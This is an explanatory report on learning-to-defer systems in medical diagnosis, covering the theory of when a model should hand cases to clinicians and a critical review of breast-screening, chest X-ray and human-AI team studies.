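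These percentages are averages over patients whose inputs to the system are similar, so nobody can observe them for a single patient. The rejector has to estimate them from past cases.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Developers usually train a model by adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps, each of which reduces the loss. This doesn't work when the loss is a count of errors. A tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute designed so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error count.

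Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as an extra diagnosis. For each lesion, the system divides 100% among "melanoma", "benign" and "defer", and the largest share wins. The surrogate loss for one case is:

−log(share of the true diagnosis) − 1(M = Y) × log(share of "defer")

The first term rewards the system for giving a large share to the true diagnosis. The second rewards it for giving a large share to "defer", but only when the clinician was right.

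Suppose 100 past lesions look identical to the system, 70 of them are melanomas, and the dermatologist was right about 90 of the 100. The loss is smallest when the shares for "melanoma", "benign" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 90, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. This is the right choice because the dermatologist is right 90% of the time, while always answering "melanoma" would be right 70% of the time. A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it always leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern.

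A poor surrogate loss can produce a system that never defers. This happened when Mozannar and Sontag tested an extension of Madras and colleagues' original loss on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so training never favoured handing over a case.

### Joint training and two-stage deferral

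Training the classifier and the rejector together lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the sick and the healthy. A line trained on everyone is likely to fit neither group, but with joint training the rejector can send the larger group to the expert while the classifier fits its line to the smaller one.

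In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training separate models of the truth and the expert and comparing their confidence. On the photographs, with a simulated expert and 2,000 training images, joint training scored 70.1% and the separate models scored 62.3%. With the full training set, joint training's average advantage was about one point. It therefore seems most useful when data are scarce or the classifier is simple.

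Specialisation has a drawback, however. In the version that did best in the 200 simulations, the classifier learned nothing from cases the expert had got right, so a hospital could not rely on it as a backup when the expert was away.

Joint training is also impossible if the hospital buys a model it can't alter. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses the two-stage form for this situation. The hospital runs the fixed model on past cases with clinicians' answers and a reference standard, then trains a separate rejector to predict whether the model or the clinician will be right. In the paper's tests on chest X-rays, simple rejectors did better than one trained with a formal surrogate loss.

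It helps to give the rejector the model's output as well as the patient's data. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that without this output, the rejector has to learn from the data alone where the model is strong, as well as where the clinician is.

Sun and colleagues add a third option, handing over the case and showing the clinician the model's output. Suppose the model is right about a certain kind of image 80% of the time, while a radiologist is right 88% of the time on her own but 84% of the time after seeing the model's output, because it draws her attention to the wrong place. The rejector should then send her the image without the output.

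*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to assistance, where a person makes every decision. The system shows extra information, such as a model's prediction, only when the estimated reduction in the person's chance of error is large enough to justify using part of a limited budget. To estimate this reduction, the researchers have some people judge each case with the information and others judge it without. In two user studies, the learned rule did about as well as, or better than, letting people choose when to see the information.

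### Limited time, several clinicians and unequal errors

A hospital may know how many cases its clinicians can read but not how to put a price on each reading. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that when the model and the share of cases for humans are fixed, the best rule still compares the model's and the clinician's expected errors on each case. If clinicians can read 200 of the day's 1,000 cases, the system should rank the cases by how much a clinician is expected to improve on the model and send the top 200. If clinicians are expected to do better on only 150, it should send only those, unless the hospital requires them to read all 200.

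A fixed daily quota does not account for queues. Sending one more scan to a radiologist does little harm when she is free but can delay urgent patients when 40 scans are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem of overloaded experts.

When several clinicians are available, the system adds each one's fee to her expected loss and compares the totals. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that the system should consult a clinician only if doing so is expected to reduce the loss by more than her fee. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of scan, a general radiologist 88% and a breast specialist 93%, and the clinicians' fees are 3 and 10 points. Subtracting the fees leaves 80 for the model, 85 for the general radiologist and 83 for the specialist, so the scan should go to the general radiologist, although the specialist is more accurate.

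The rule can also give different weights to different errors. Take the earlier example of women to whom the model gives a 4% probability of cancer, and a radiologist who flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. For every 1,000 such women:

| | Missed cancers | Needless recalls | Correct decisions | Harm if a missed cancer counts as 50 needless recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sends all home | 40 | 0 | 960 | 2,000 |
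| Model recalls all | 0 | 960 | 40 | 960 |
| Radiologist decides | 4 | 48 | 948 | 248 |

If all errors count equally, the model should keep these cases and send every woman home, because that gives the most correct decisions. If a missed cancer is as bad as 50 needless recalls, the radiologist should decide. Compared with the model's better option, her decisions avoid harm equal to 712 needless recalls, so consulting her is worthwhile if each reading counts as less than about 0.7 of a needless recall.

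These weights and fees may change after the hospital installs the system, for example when a radiologist leaves. To avoid retraining, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, first train the system to predict what happens under each option. Once the hospital supplies the current weights and fees, the system favours the options with the lowest expected loss.

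A deferral system can lower average loss and still treat some groups worse. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when a rejector chose between them by comparing their confidence. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a deferral system is fair by checking the model and the clinicians separately. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Should Predict?* how to require equal error rates across groups for the whole system.

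### When the rejector lacks the clinician's evidence

To follow the optimal rule, the rejector must find the cases where the clinician is better than the model. Suppose 100 emergency patients have identical vital signs and blood results. For 50 of them, the patient's own account of the symptoms points to the diagnosis. The doctor correctly diagnoses 48 of these 50 patients and 27 of the other 50, while the model correctly diagnoses 40 in each group.

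A rejector that treats all 100 patients as one group will correctly estimate that the doctor is right 75% of the time and the model 80%. It will therefore leave every case to the model, which will be right about 80 patients. Sending the doctor only the patients whose accounts are informative would give 48 + 40 = 88 right answers. The rejector's estimates are perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but the group is too broad because it combines patients whose accounts are informative with patients whose accounts are not.

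Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated rejector minimises the system's errors only if the groups it distinguishes separate the cases where the clinician should decide from those where the model should. If the patients in the two halves differed in age, and the system's data included age, a finer rejector could separate them. But if they differ only in what they tell the doctor, no amount of training on the existing data can separate them.

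This is a serious limitation, because the reason to involve a clinician is often that she has information the rejector can't see. The loss disappears only if her extra information never changes which of the two is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues add that if the rejector could distinguish cases as finely as the clinician does, it might learn so much of her expertise that the system no longer needed her.

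Combining the two opinions avoids this difficulty because the clinician's answer reflects some of the information that the model can't see. But she has to read every case in which the system combines them. In the method of Pugnana and colleagues, the system asks the clinician for evidence and gives it to a second model trained to use it. Under their optimal rule, the system asks her when the expected improvement over the first model is large enough for the budget. This can make each consultation more useful, but the system must still choose which patients to ask about before it has her evidence.

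### How hard is it to find the best system?

Finding the best classifier and rejector can be computationally hard, even with all the relevant data. The best classifier depends on which cases it keeps, and that choice depends in turn on the classifier. Mozannar and colleagues studied a simple version in which the classifier and the rejector each divide patients with a straight line, or its equivalent when there are many measurements. They assumed that some pair of lines, together with the clinician, makes no errors.

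If a line perfectly separates the sick from the healthy, a computer can find it efficiently when the model never defers. A model that can defer also needs a second line, to separate the cases it keeps from those it hands to a clinician. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair of lines with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless two classes of problem, NP and RP, are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

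The proof uses a clinician who always answers "healthy". The system can then diagnose disease only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier flags it, so a patient must fall on the right side of two lines, one for the rejector and one for the classifier. Earlier work had shown that finding two such lines from examples is hard.

The theorem covers the worst case, and a particular hospital's data may be much easier. Mozannar and colleagues also offer an exact method that can handle moderately large problems, and a new surrogate loss. If a perfect pair exists, minimizing this loss gives one, although training may not reach the minimum. Many older surrogates lack this property, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), because their consistency holds only for models with unlimited flexibility.

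De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, prove a hardness result for a different kind of team, in which the system gives the expert a shortlist of possible answers and she must choose from it. In one example, three diagnoses have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert confuses the most likely diagnosis with each of the other two, but never confuses those two with each other. With all three on the list, she is right 49% of the time. Removing the most likely one raises this to 60%, because she then always recognises the other two.

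De Toni and colleagues show that finding the best shortlist is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even guaranteeing a reasonably good approximation is hard. This matters mainly when there are many possible answers, since a computer can easily try all seven non-empty shortlists that can be made from three diagnoses. When there are more possible answers, they propose building the shortlist by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy. In their simulations, the resulting shortlists were nearly as good as the best possible ones.

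### Too few clinicians' opinions

To train a rejector, the component that decides which cases go to a clinician, a hospital needs a clinician's answer and a reference standard for the same cases. The two must come from separate sources, or the clinician will be scored as correct every time. Mozannar and colleagues suggest comparing one radiologist's answer with the consensus of at least three others, which requires paying for at least four readings of each image.

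Clinicians may need to label fewer cases if those cases are chosen carefully. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for choosing them. Another approach is to use a small set of labelled cases to learn where the expert tends to err, then predict her likely errors on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with 50,000 photographs that had no human answers and about 5,000 that did. The system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a method based on confidence and 95.2% for the simulated human, whose answers came from real annotators.

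Sun and colleagues had opinions from up to ten radiologists for each of 324 chest X-rays, but the group of radiologists varied from image to image. There were too few readings to train a rejector for each radiologist, so the researchers pooled the radiologists' opinions into one artificial expert. Such a rejector learns where the pooled opinion tends to be right, but the radiologist on duty may be right on different cases. For example, a radiologist who is unusually good at spotting fractures would receive no more fracture cases than her colleagues.

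### When the clinician's accuracy changes

The basic rule assumes that a clinician's chance of being right about a case doesn't depend on when she reads it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If the dermatologist's accuracy on lesions like Carol's falls from 95% to 88% over a morning, her advantage over the model shrinks from 10 points to 3. If consulting her is worthwhile only when it adds more than 5 points of accuracy, the system should send her such cases at nine o'clock but not at noon.

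Mou and colleagues use a rejector that keeps a running record of whether the clinician's recent answers were right. The method was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer in three tasks, including chest X-ray diagnosis, but the experts in the tests were simulated. The rejector also needs feedback on the clinician's answers, which can take years to arrive in breast screening. Mou and colleagues tested the method with delayed and missing feedback, but with a delay of years it can't detect fatigue on the same day.

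*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead predicts fatigue from how many cases the person has already handled. During training, the method simulates people who tire in many different ways and make more mistakes as they tire. It can therefore adjust to a person's fatigue before anyone has checked their answers, but only if real fatigue resembles the simulated patterns.

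Deferral may also change how clinicians perform. Suppose a radiologist is right about 99% of easy scans and 80% of hard ones, and nine in ten scans are easy. She is right 97% of the time overall. If the model handles the easy scans and she reads only the hard ones, her accuracy falls to 80%, but this is harmless in itself because she is no worse on any given scan. If the model would be right about 75% of the hard scans, sending them to her raises accuracy on those scans by five percentage points.

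The problem arises if a day of nothing but hard scans tires her and lowers her accuracy on them to 70%. Deferral then lowers accuracy by five points, although records from before the system was introduced still show a gain of five. Her answers may also depend on what the system shows her. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when told that the model had deferred a case but not shown its prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore have the system choose both when to consult the clinician and what to show her.

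Once the system is in use, a hospital can update its estimates by recording clinicians' answers and retraining the rejector. But those answers will cover only the cases the system hands over. To learn whether clinicians have become better or worse at the cases the model normally decides, the hospital would have to keep sending them a random sample of those cases.

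## Has deferral beaten both the clinician and the model on clinical data?

Deferral has beaten both the clinician and the model in several studies of breast screening and chest X-rays, but nearly all of these studies are replays. Researchers take old cases for which they already have the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the reference standard, and calculate what a deferral system would have decided. When the system hands over a case, they use the clinician's recorded opinion. Clinicians don't work with the system during a replay, and it doesn't affect patients' care.

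### How CoDoC finds the cases to hand over

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested CoDoC on mammograms from Britain and the United States and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which funded the study. CoDoC is a rejector for a model that the hospital can't alter. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's verdict and whether the patient had the disease, but not the image. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

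CoDoC applies the optimal deferral rule separately at each score. Suppose a model recalls every woman with a score above 0.5, and a hospital uses its records to work out what would change if a radiologist decided instead. The figures are invented:

| Model's score | Model's decision | Effect of handing these women to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | no recall | 1 more cancer found, 240 more needless recalls |
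| 0.3–0.4 | no recall | 7 more cancers found, 15 more needless recalls |
| 0.6–0.7 | recall | 2 more cancers missed, 90 fewer needless recalls |
| 0.9–1.0 | recall | 6 more cancers missed, 12 fewer needless recalls |

If the hospital would accept 20 needless recalls to find one more cancer, the radiologist should decide in the two middle rows and the model in the other two. Dvijotham and colleagues call the net benefit at each score the advantage function, and CoDoC defers to the radiologist wherever the function is positive.

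When the records contain few cancers, a single case can shift the edges of this range, so CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores. In an American dataset with 26 cancers for setting the range, smoothing worked better on new cases than searching directly for the best thresholds. With large datasets, the two methods gave almost the same results.

### CoDoC in breast screening

The British test covered 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

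| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for few false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers and arbitration, set for few false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers and arbitration, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

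When CoDoC handed cases to the usual two readers and was set to keep false alarms low, it did better than both the readers and the model. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same number of cancers found, and 66% less work for readers, who would have made 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The specificities in the table imply a smaller reduction in false positives of about a fifth, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women.

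Dvijotham and colleagues also state that CoDoC with only the first reader was more accurate than double reading, while needing just 0.15 readings per woman. The table doesn't support the claim about accuracy. CoDoC's sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers to avoid about 100 false alarms, which many screening services would not accept.

CoDoC improved the sensitivity, the specificity or both for every individual reader whose opinions were not in its training data. For women over 70, the model's specificity was much worse than the reader's. CoDoC deferred to the reader more often for these women, although it was not given their ages, but it still did not outperform the reader.

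A weak model was useful in one of the American datasets. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 84.5%, compared with 86.7% and 70.0% for the model. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity, raised specificity to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, so finding or missing one changes sensitivity by about three points. Also, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Cancers that the radiologist missed would therefore often have been labeled healthy, and clearing them would have counted as correct.

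### Two tuberculosis systems that deferral could not improve

The Bangladeshi data came from 23,954 people who attended three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka. Radiologists judged whether each chest X-ray looked suspicious enough to justify a genetic test of the patient's sputum, and the result of that test was the reference standard. They had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the radiologists' opinions with the output of each of five commercial models, using half of the cases to set CoDoC's range and half to test it.

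| Manufacturer | Model: sensitivity / specificity | CoDoC: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

For the first three models, CoDoC raised specificity with almost no loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. For the last two, it raised specificity but lowered sensitivity by a point or more. The hospital could probably have made a similar trade without paying a radiologist, by raising the model's threshold.

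Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rejector could have helped by letting CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and learn directly from the test cases. This amounts to giving it the answers in advance. Even so, it could barely improve on the two most accurate of the five models, so no rule based only on their scores could have done much better. A rejector that also used the X-ray or the patient's history might have found cases where the radiologists had an advantage, but the study did not test one.

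### Decision referral in German mammography

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a similar system retrospectively on records from the German screening programme. The model clears women with very low scores, flags women with very high scores, and refers the rest to a radiologist, who does not see the model's output. The researchers chose the two thresholds using data from six screening sites, then tested the system on other women from those sites and on women from two new sites. The company Vara, which employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

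| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Original six sites** | | |
| Radiologist | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Model | 84.2% | 89.5% |
| Combination | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| **Two new sites** | | |
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Combination | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combination had higher sensitivity and specificity than either the radiologists or the model alone, even though the model was less accurate than the average radiologist. This was possible because the model did better than radiologists on the cases it was confident about. At the new sites, the model correctly cleared 63% of all examinations. With a setting that cleared 74%, the combination's specificity rose further, to 95.9%, but its sensitivity was no better than the radiologists'.

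These figures compare the combination with one radiologist, while German screening uses two. The study included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the programme's sensitivity is 100% by definition and no combination could exceed it. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* made the more demanding comparison, with an existing multi-reader programme, in a simulation using Australian records. Adding a model as a second reader, or letting it decide only high-confidence cases, raised the programme's sensitivity by 1.9 to 2.5% and its specificity by up to 0.6%.

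Leibig and colleagues also left out interval cancers, which probably made their system look less useful than it was. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that, in Norwegian records, the 3% of examinations with the highest cancer scores included 19% of the interval cancers. A system that flagged those women might have found some of the cancers earlier. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores included 34.5% of the interval cancers, but clearing those examinations would not have increased the number of cancers missed, because the readers had missed these cancers too.

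### A surprisingly large gain on chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues compared ordinary deferral with their version that has the third option of showing the clinician the model's output. Their 324 chest X-rays came from an earlier experiment, Collab-CXR, in which radiologists had read them with and without that output. For each X-ray, the question was which of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, were present. The researchers then repeated the test on two larger datasets. The table shows the share of correct answers:

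| Dataset | Model | Reader | Reader shown output | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, readers who always saw the model's output made 77 errors per 1,000 answers. The third option reduced this to 25, with the system handing over 38% of cases.

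But the rejector did just as well, at 97.5%, when its only input was the finding in question. Without the image or the model's output, it had to make the same choice for every patient on a given finding. A hospital could replace it with a list of 14 lines, such as "fracture: use the model". The result therefore gives no evidence that the rejector could identify which patients needed a radiologist.

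It is also unclear why a third option would help such a list so much. Sun and colleagues designed their simulations for the larger datasets to resemble Collab-CXR. In those simulations, the accuracy of readers who saw the model's output fell between the model's accuracy and that of unaided readers on all but one or two of the 14 findings. If this was also true of the real readings, the third option could improve only one or two lines of the list. To raise overall accuracy by 5.5 points, it would have to raise accuracy by almost 40 points on each of two findings, or by 77 points on one.

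A more likely explanation is that ordinary deferral failed to learn a good list. It scored 92.0%, the same as the model, which is what a rejector would score if it never handed over a case. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the small training set. If so, much of the gain might be available without showing anyone the model's output. Comparing both systems with the best fixed list drawn up from the training images alone would show whether this is true.

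The readings are another reason for doubt, because the pooled "reader" in the first row is an average of several people, which no hospital could consult as a single clinician. All 20 repetitions of the experiment split the same 324 images, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere.

In the two larger datasets, the unaided readings were real, but Sun and colleagues simulated both the model's answers and the readings made with its help. They did this by randomly reversing some of the correct answers, at a different rate for each finding. Random errors overlap less than errors that occur when the same shadow misleads both a radiologist and a model, so the system probably had more errors it could correct than it would in practice.

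### Language models that explain why they defer

A language model can hand over a case together with reasons for and against a diagnosis. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system to read spinal MRI reports and decide whether each described a narrowing at a particular place in the lower spine. They obtained one probability from the model's written answer and another from its internal activity. The system can use either probability or their average, and it defers the cases closest to 50%.

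In a pilot study, 20 researchers with a biomedical background judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Each participant answered first and moved on if their answer matched the model's. Otherwise, they saw the model's reasons and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better with the guidance than either they or the model did alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong.

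On the deferred cases, the participants and the model together did better than either alone, but the participants were not specialists in spinal disorders, and specialists might have gained less. The participants were also extracting a fact from a report that a radiologist had already written, which is easier than making a diagnosis from the scan. They never reconsidered answers that matched the model's, so any errors they shared with it remained.

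Such a system also depends on the model handing over the right cases, and a model that diagnoses well may be bad at this. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites studies in which models rarely abstained when abstaining mattered clinically. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) examines language models that can also ask for more information about the patient before they decide or hand over the case. This could help when the model is uncertain only because it lacks a detail such as a recent fall.

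### Why a replay can be wrong

In a replay, researchers assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case will decide as she would have without the system. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these.

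Everyone judged three patients unaided and then six with a model. One randomly chosen group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the decisions for which the system would hide the prediction:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
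|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Shown the prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Told that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

A replay would use the first row's figures in place of the third's. The seven-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience may help. But Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, and the experienced clinicians also differed in age and profession.

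The effect might be smaller in a system like CoDoC, which hands over the whole case. In this experiment, clinicians often saw predictions for some diseases but not others, and those predictions may have drawn their attention away from the other diseases. Tiredness could also explain part of the difference, because the unaided cases always came first.

A replay can also underestimate a team's performance. A radiologist who reads a third as many mammograms as usual could spend longer on each, and she may take more care if she knows that no second reader will check her work.

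The model's share of the decisions may also change in practice. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept all of the model's confident answers. In their proposed system, though, the radiologist sees a pre-filled normal report or a warning and can overrule either. She might correct some of the model's errors, but might also dismiss warnings about real cancers.

Some studies report only the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, which is not enough to judge the team. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* describes a model that helps decide whether patients with an eye disease need an injection. The model was right in 92.3% of the 323 cases it would keep, compared with 85% of all 412. But it was right in 53 of the 89 cases it would hand over, so the team would beat the model only if clinicians got more than 53 of those right.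 The published analysis does not report how many they got right.

### A prospective trial in Spain

In a Córdoba trial published in March 2026, Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the mammograms of 31,301 women as they came in for screening. In one, two radiologists read every examination as usual. In the other, a model cleared the examinations it rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with the model's help.

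The second strategy reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it recalled 55 women per 1,000 instead of 48, and so failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. For every 1,000 women, the service would find one more cancer and cause six more false alarms. In women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image, the work fell by 65.5% while cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same.

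The extra cancers must have come from the help that radiologists received with the remaining examinations, because deferral clears women without a reading and so finds no cancers. Deferral saved work, at the risk of clearing a woman with cancer. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the model, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the second strategy missed 11 cancers. In 10 of these cases, only one of the two radiologists in the usual strategy had spotted the cancer.

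The trial did not include a strategy in which the model decided every case, so it can't show whether the team was more accurate than the model alone.

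## Does a clinician who sees the model's answer do better than the model alone?

In studies that scored the clinician, the model and the two together, clinicians who saw the model's answer usually did no better than the model alone. Studies that compare assisted clinicians only with unaided ones tend to report an improvement, but they don't show whether the model alone would have done as well.

### The average over 106 experiments

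Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from the 106 experiments in their review, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the model did alone and the two did together. In over 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input.

The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely participants' scores vary), with a correction for small samples. When they compared teams with the better of the two members alone, the average g was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If the better member scores 80% alone and participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scores 77.7%. By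 convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because g depends on how much participants' scores vary, the same value can mean many extra errors among a mixed group of volunteers but few among specialists who all score alike.

The teams did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of +0.64. This figure may be too high, because the review's statistical tests suggested that researchers publish such improvements more readily than failures. The same tests showed no sign of this bias in the comparison between the teams and whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

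The result depended heavily on whether the model or the people did better alone. In the 249 comparisons where the model did better, the team did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). In the other 121, where the people did better, the team did better than the people alone (g = +0.46). The model helped people more when it was stronger than they were (g = +0.74 against people alone), but in those experiments using the model alone would usually have been better.

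Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. By the accounting of errors earlier in this report, the stronger the model, the more likely it is that any given rejection of its advice is a mistake. This could explain the result even if everyone were equally good at judging when to trust the model. Both explanations could be true, and a comparison across experiments can't separate them.

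The true effects also varied widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average. Among 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks, the team beat both members in 140, or 44%. The average effect was close to zero for tasks with images (+0.07) and for experiments with deep learning (−0.02), the technique behind most models that read scans. For tasks with purely numerical data, it was −1.08. Results also improved over time, from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, although the interval for the later figure includes zero.

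A hospital should not treat the average of −0.23 as a forecast, because the tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, and many participants were students or paid online workers. Nearly all the experiments tested a model assisting a person. Only three divided the work between person and model in advance, and their average was +0.22, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial loss. In one of the three, a model classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. This system was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features a model used to assess each patient, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the model alone.

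### Learning when to trust the model

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the model was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the review and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback.

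The table shows the average g against the better member, with 95% credible intervals (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model):

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| Model's answers came with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Explanations may help only if people can find out whether the answers were right. Without that feedback, fluent explanations for right and wrong answers look much alike.

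This idea is promising, but little evidence supports it. Both averages in the right-hand column are compatible with no synergy, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons. No study in the review varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found that the effect kept the same direction when they adjusted for the review's other variables one at a time, but they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

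In the three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better-performing model more closely if they had informative signals about it. That would bring a team's accuracy closer to the model's. To exceed the model's accuracy, people must also learn in which cases they should not follow it.

Clinicians differ in how much feedback they get. A dermatologist who removes a suspicious mole soon gets a laboratory result, whereas a screening radiologist may not hear for years about a cancer she missed. A screening service could still give its radiologists practice on old cases with known outcomes.

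### Six clinical settings

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians had judged the same cases with and without a model, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma. Together the studies covered six settings and 8,723 reads, each of which was one clinician's judgment of one case.

They scored stated probabilities, not just right and wrong answers. If a clinician gives probability p and the true answer is y (1 for disease, 0 for none), the score is 1 − (p − y)². For a patient who has the disease, an answer of 60% scores 0.84 and an answer of 95% scores 0.9975. The table multiplies the differences by 100:

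| Setting | Assisted clinician minus unaided clinician | Assisted clinician minus model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, first design, no patient history | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Chest X-ray, first design, with history | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Chest X-ray, second design, no history | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| Chest X-ray, second design, with history | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Melanoma, model's answer | +8.4 | −2.1 |
| Melanoma, answer with explanations | +7.1 | −3.3 |

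In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians but lower than the model alone. The improvement over unaided clinicians was statistically clear in four settings, but not in the two where X-ray readers had the patient's history. The gaps between assisted clinicians and the model were about two to three times their standard errors.

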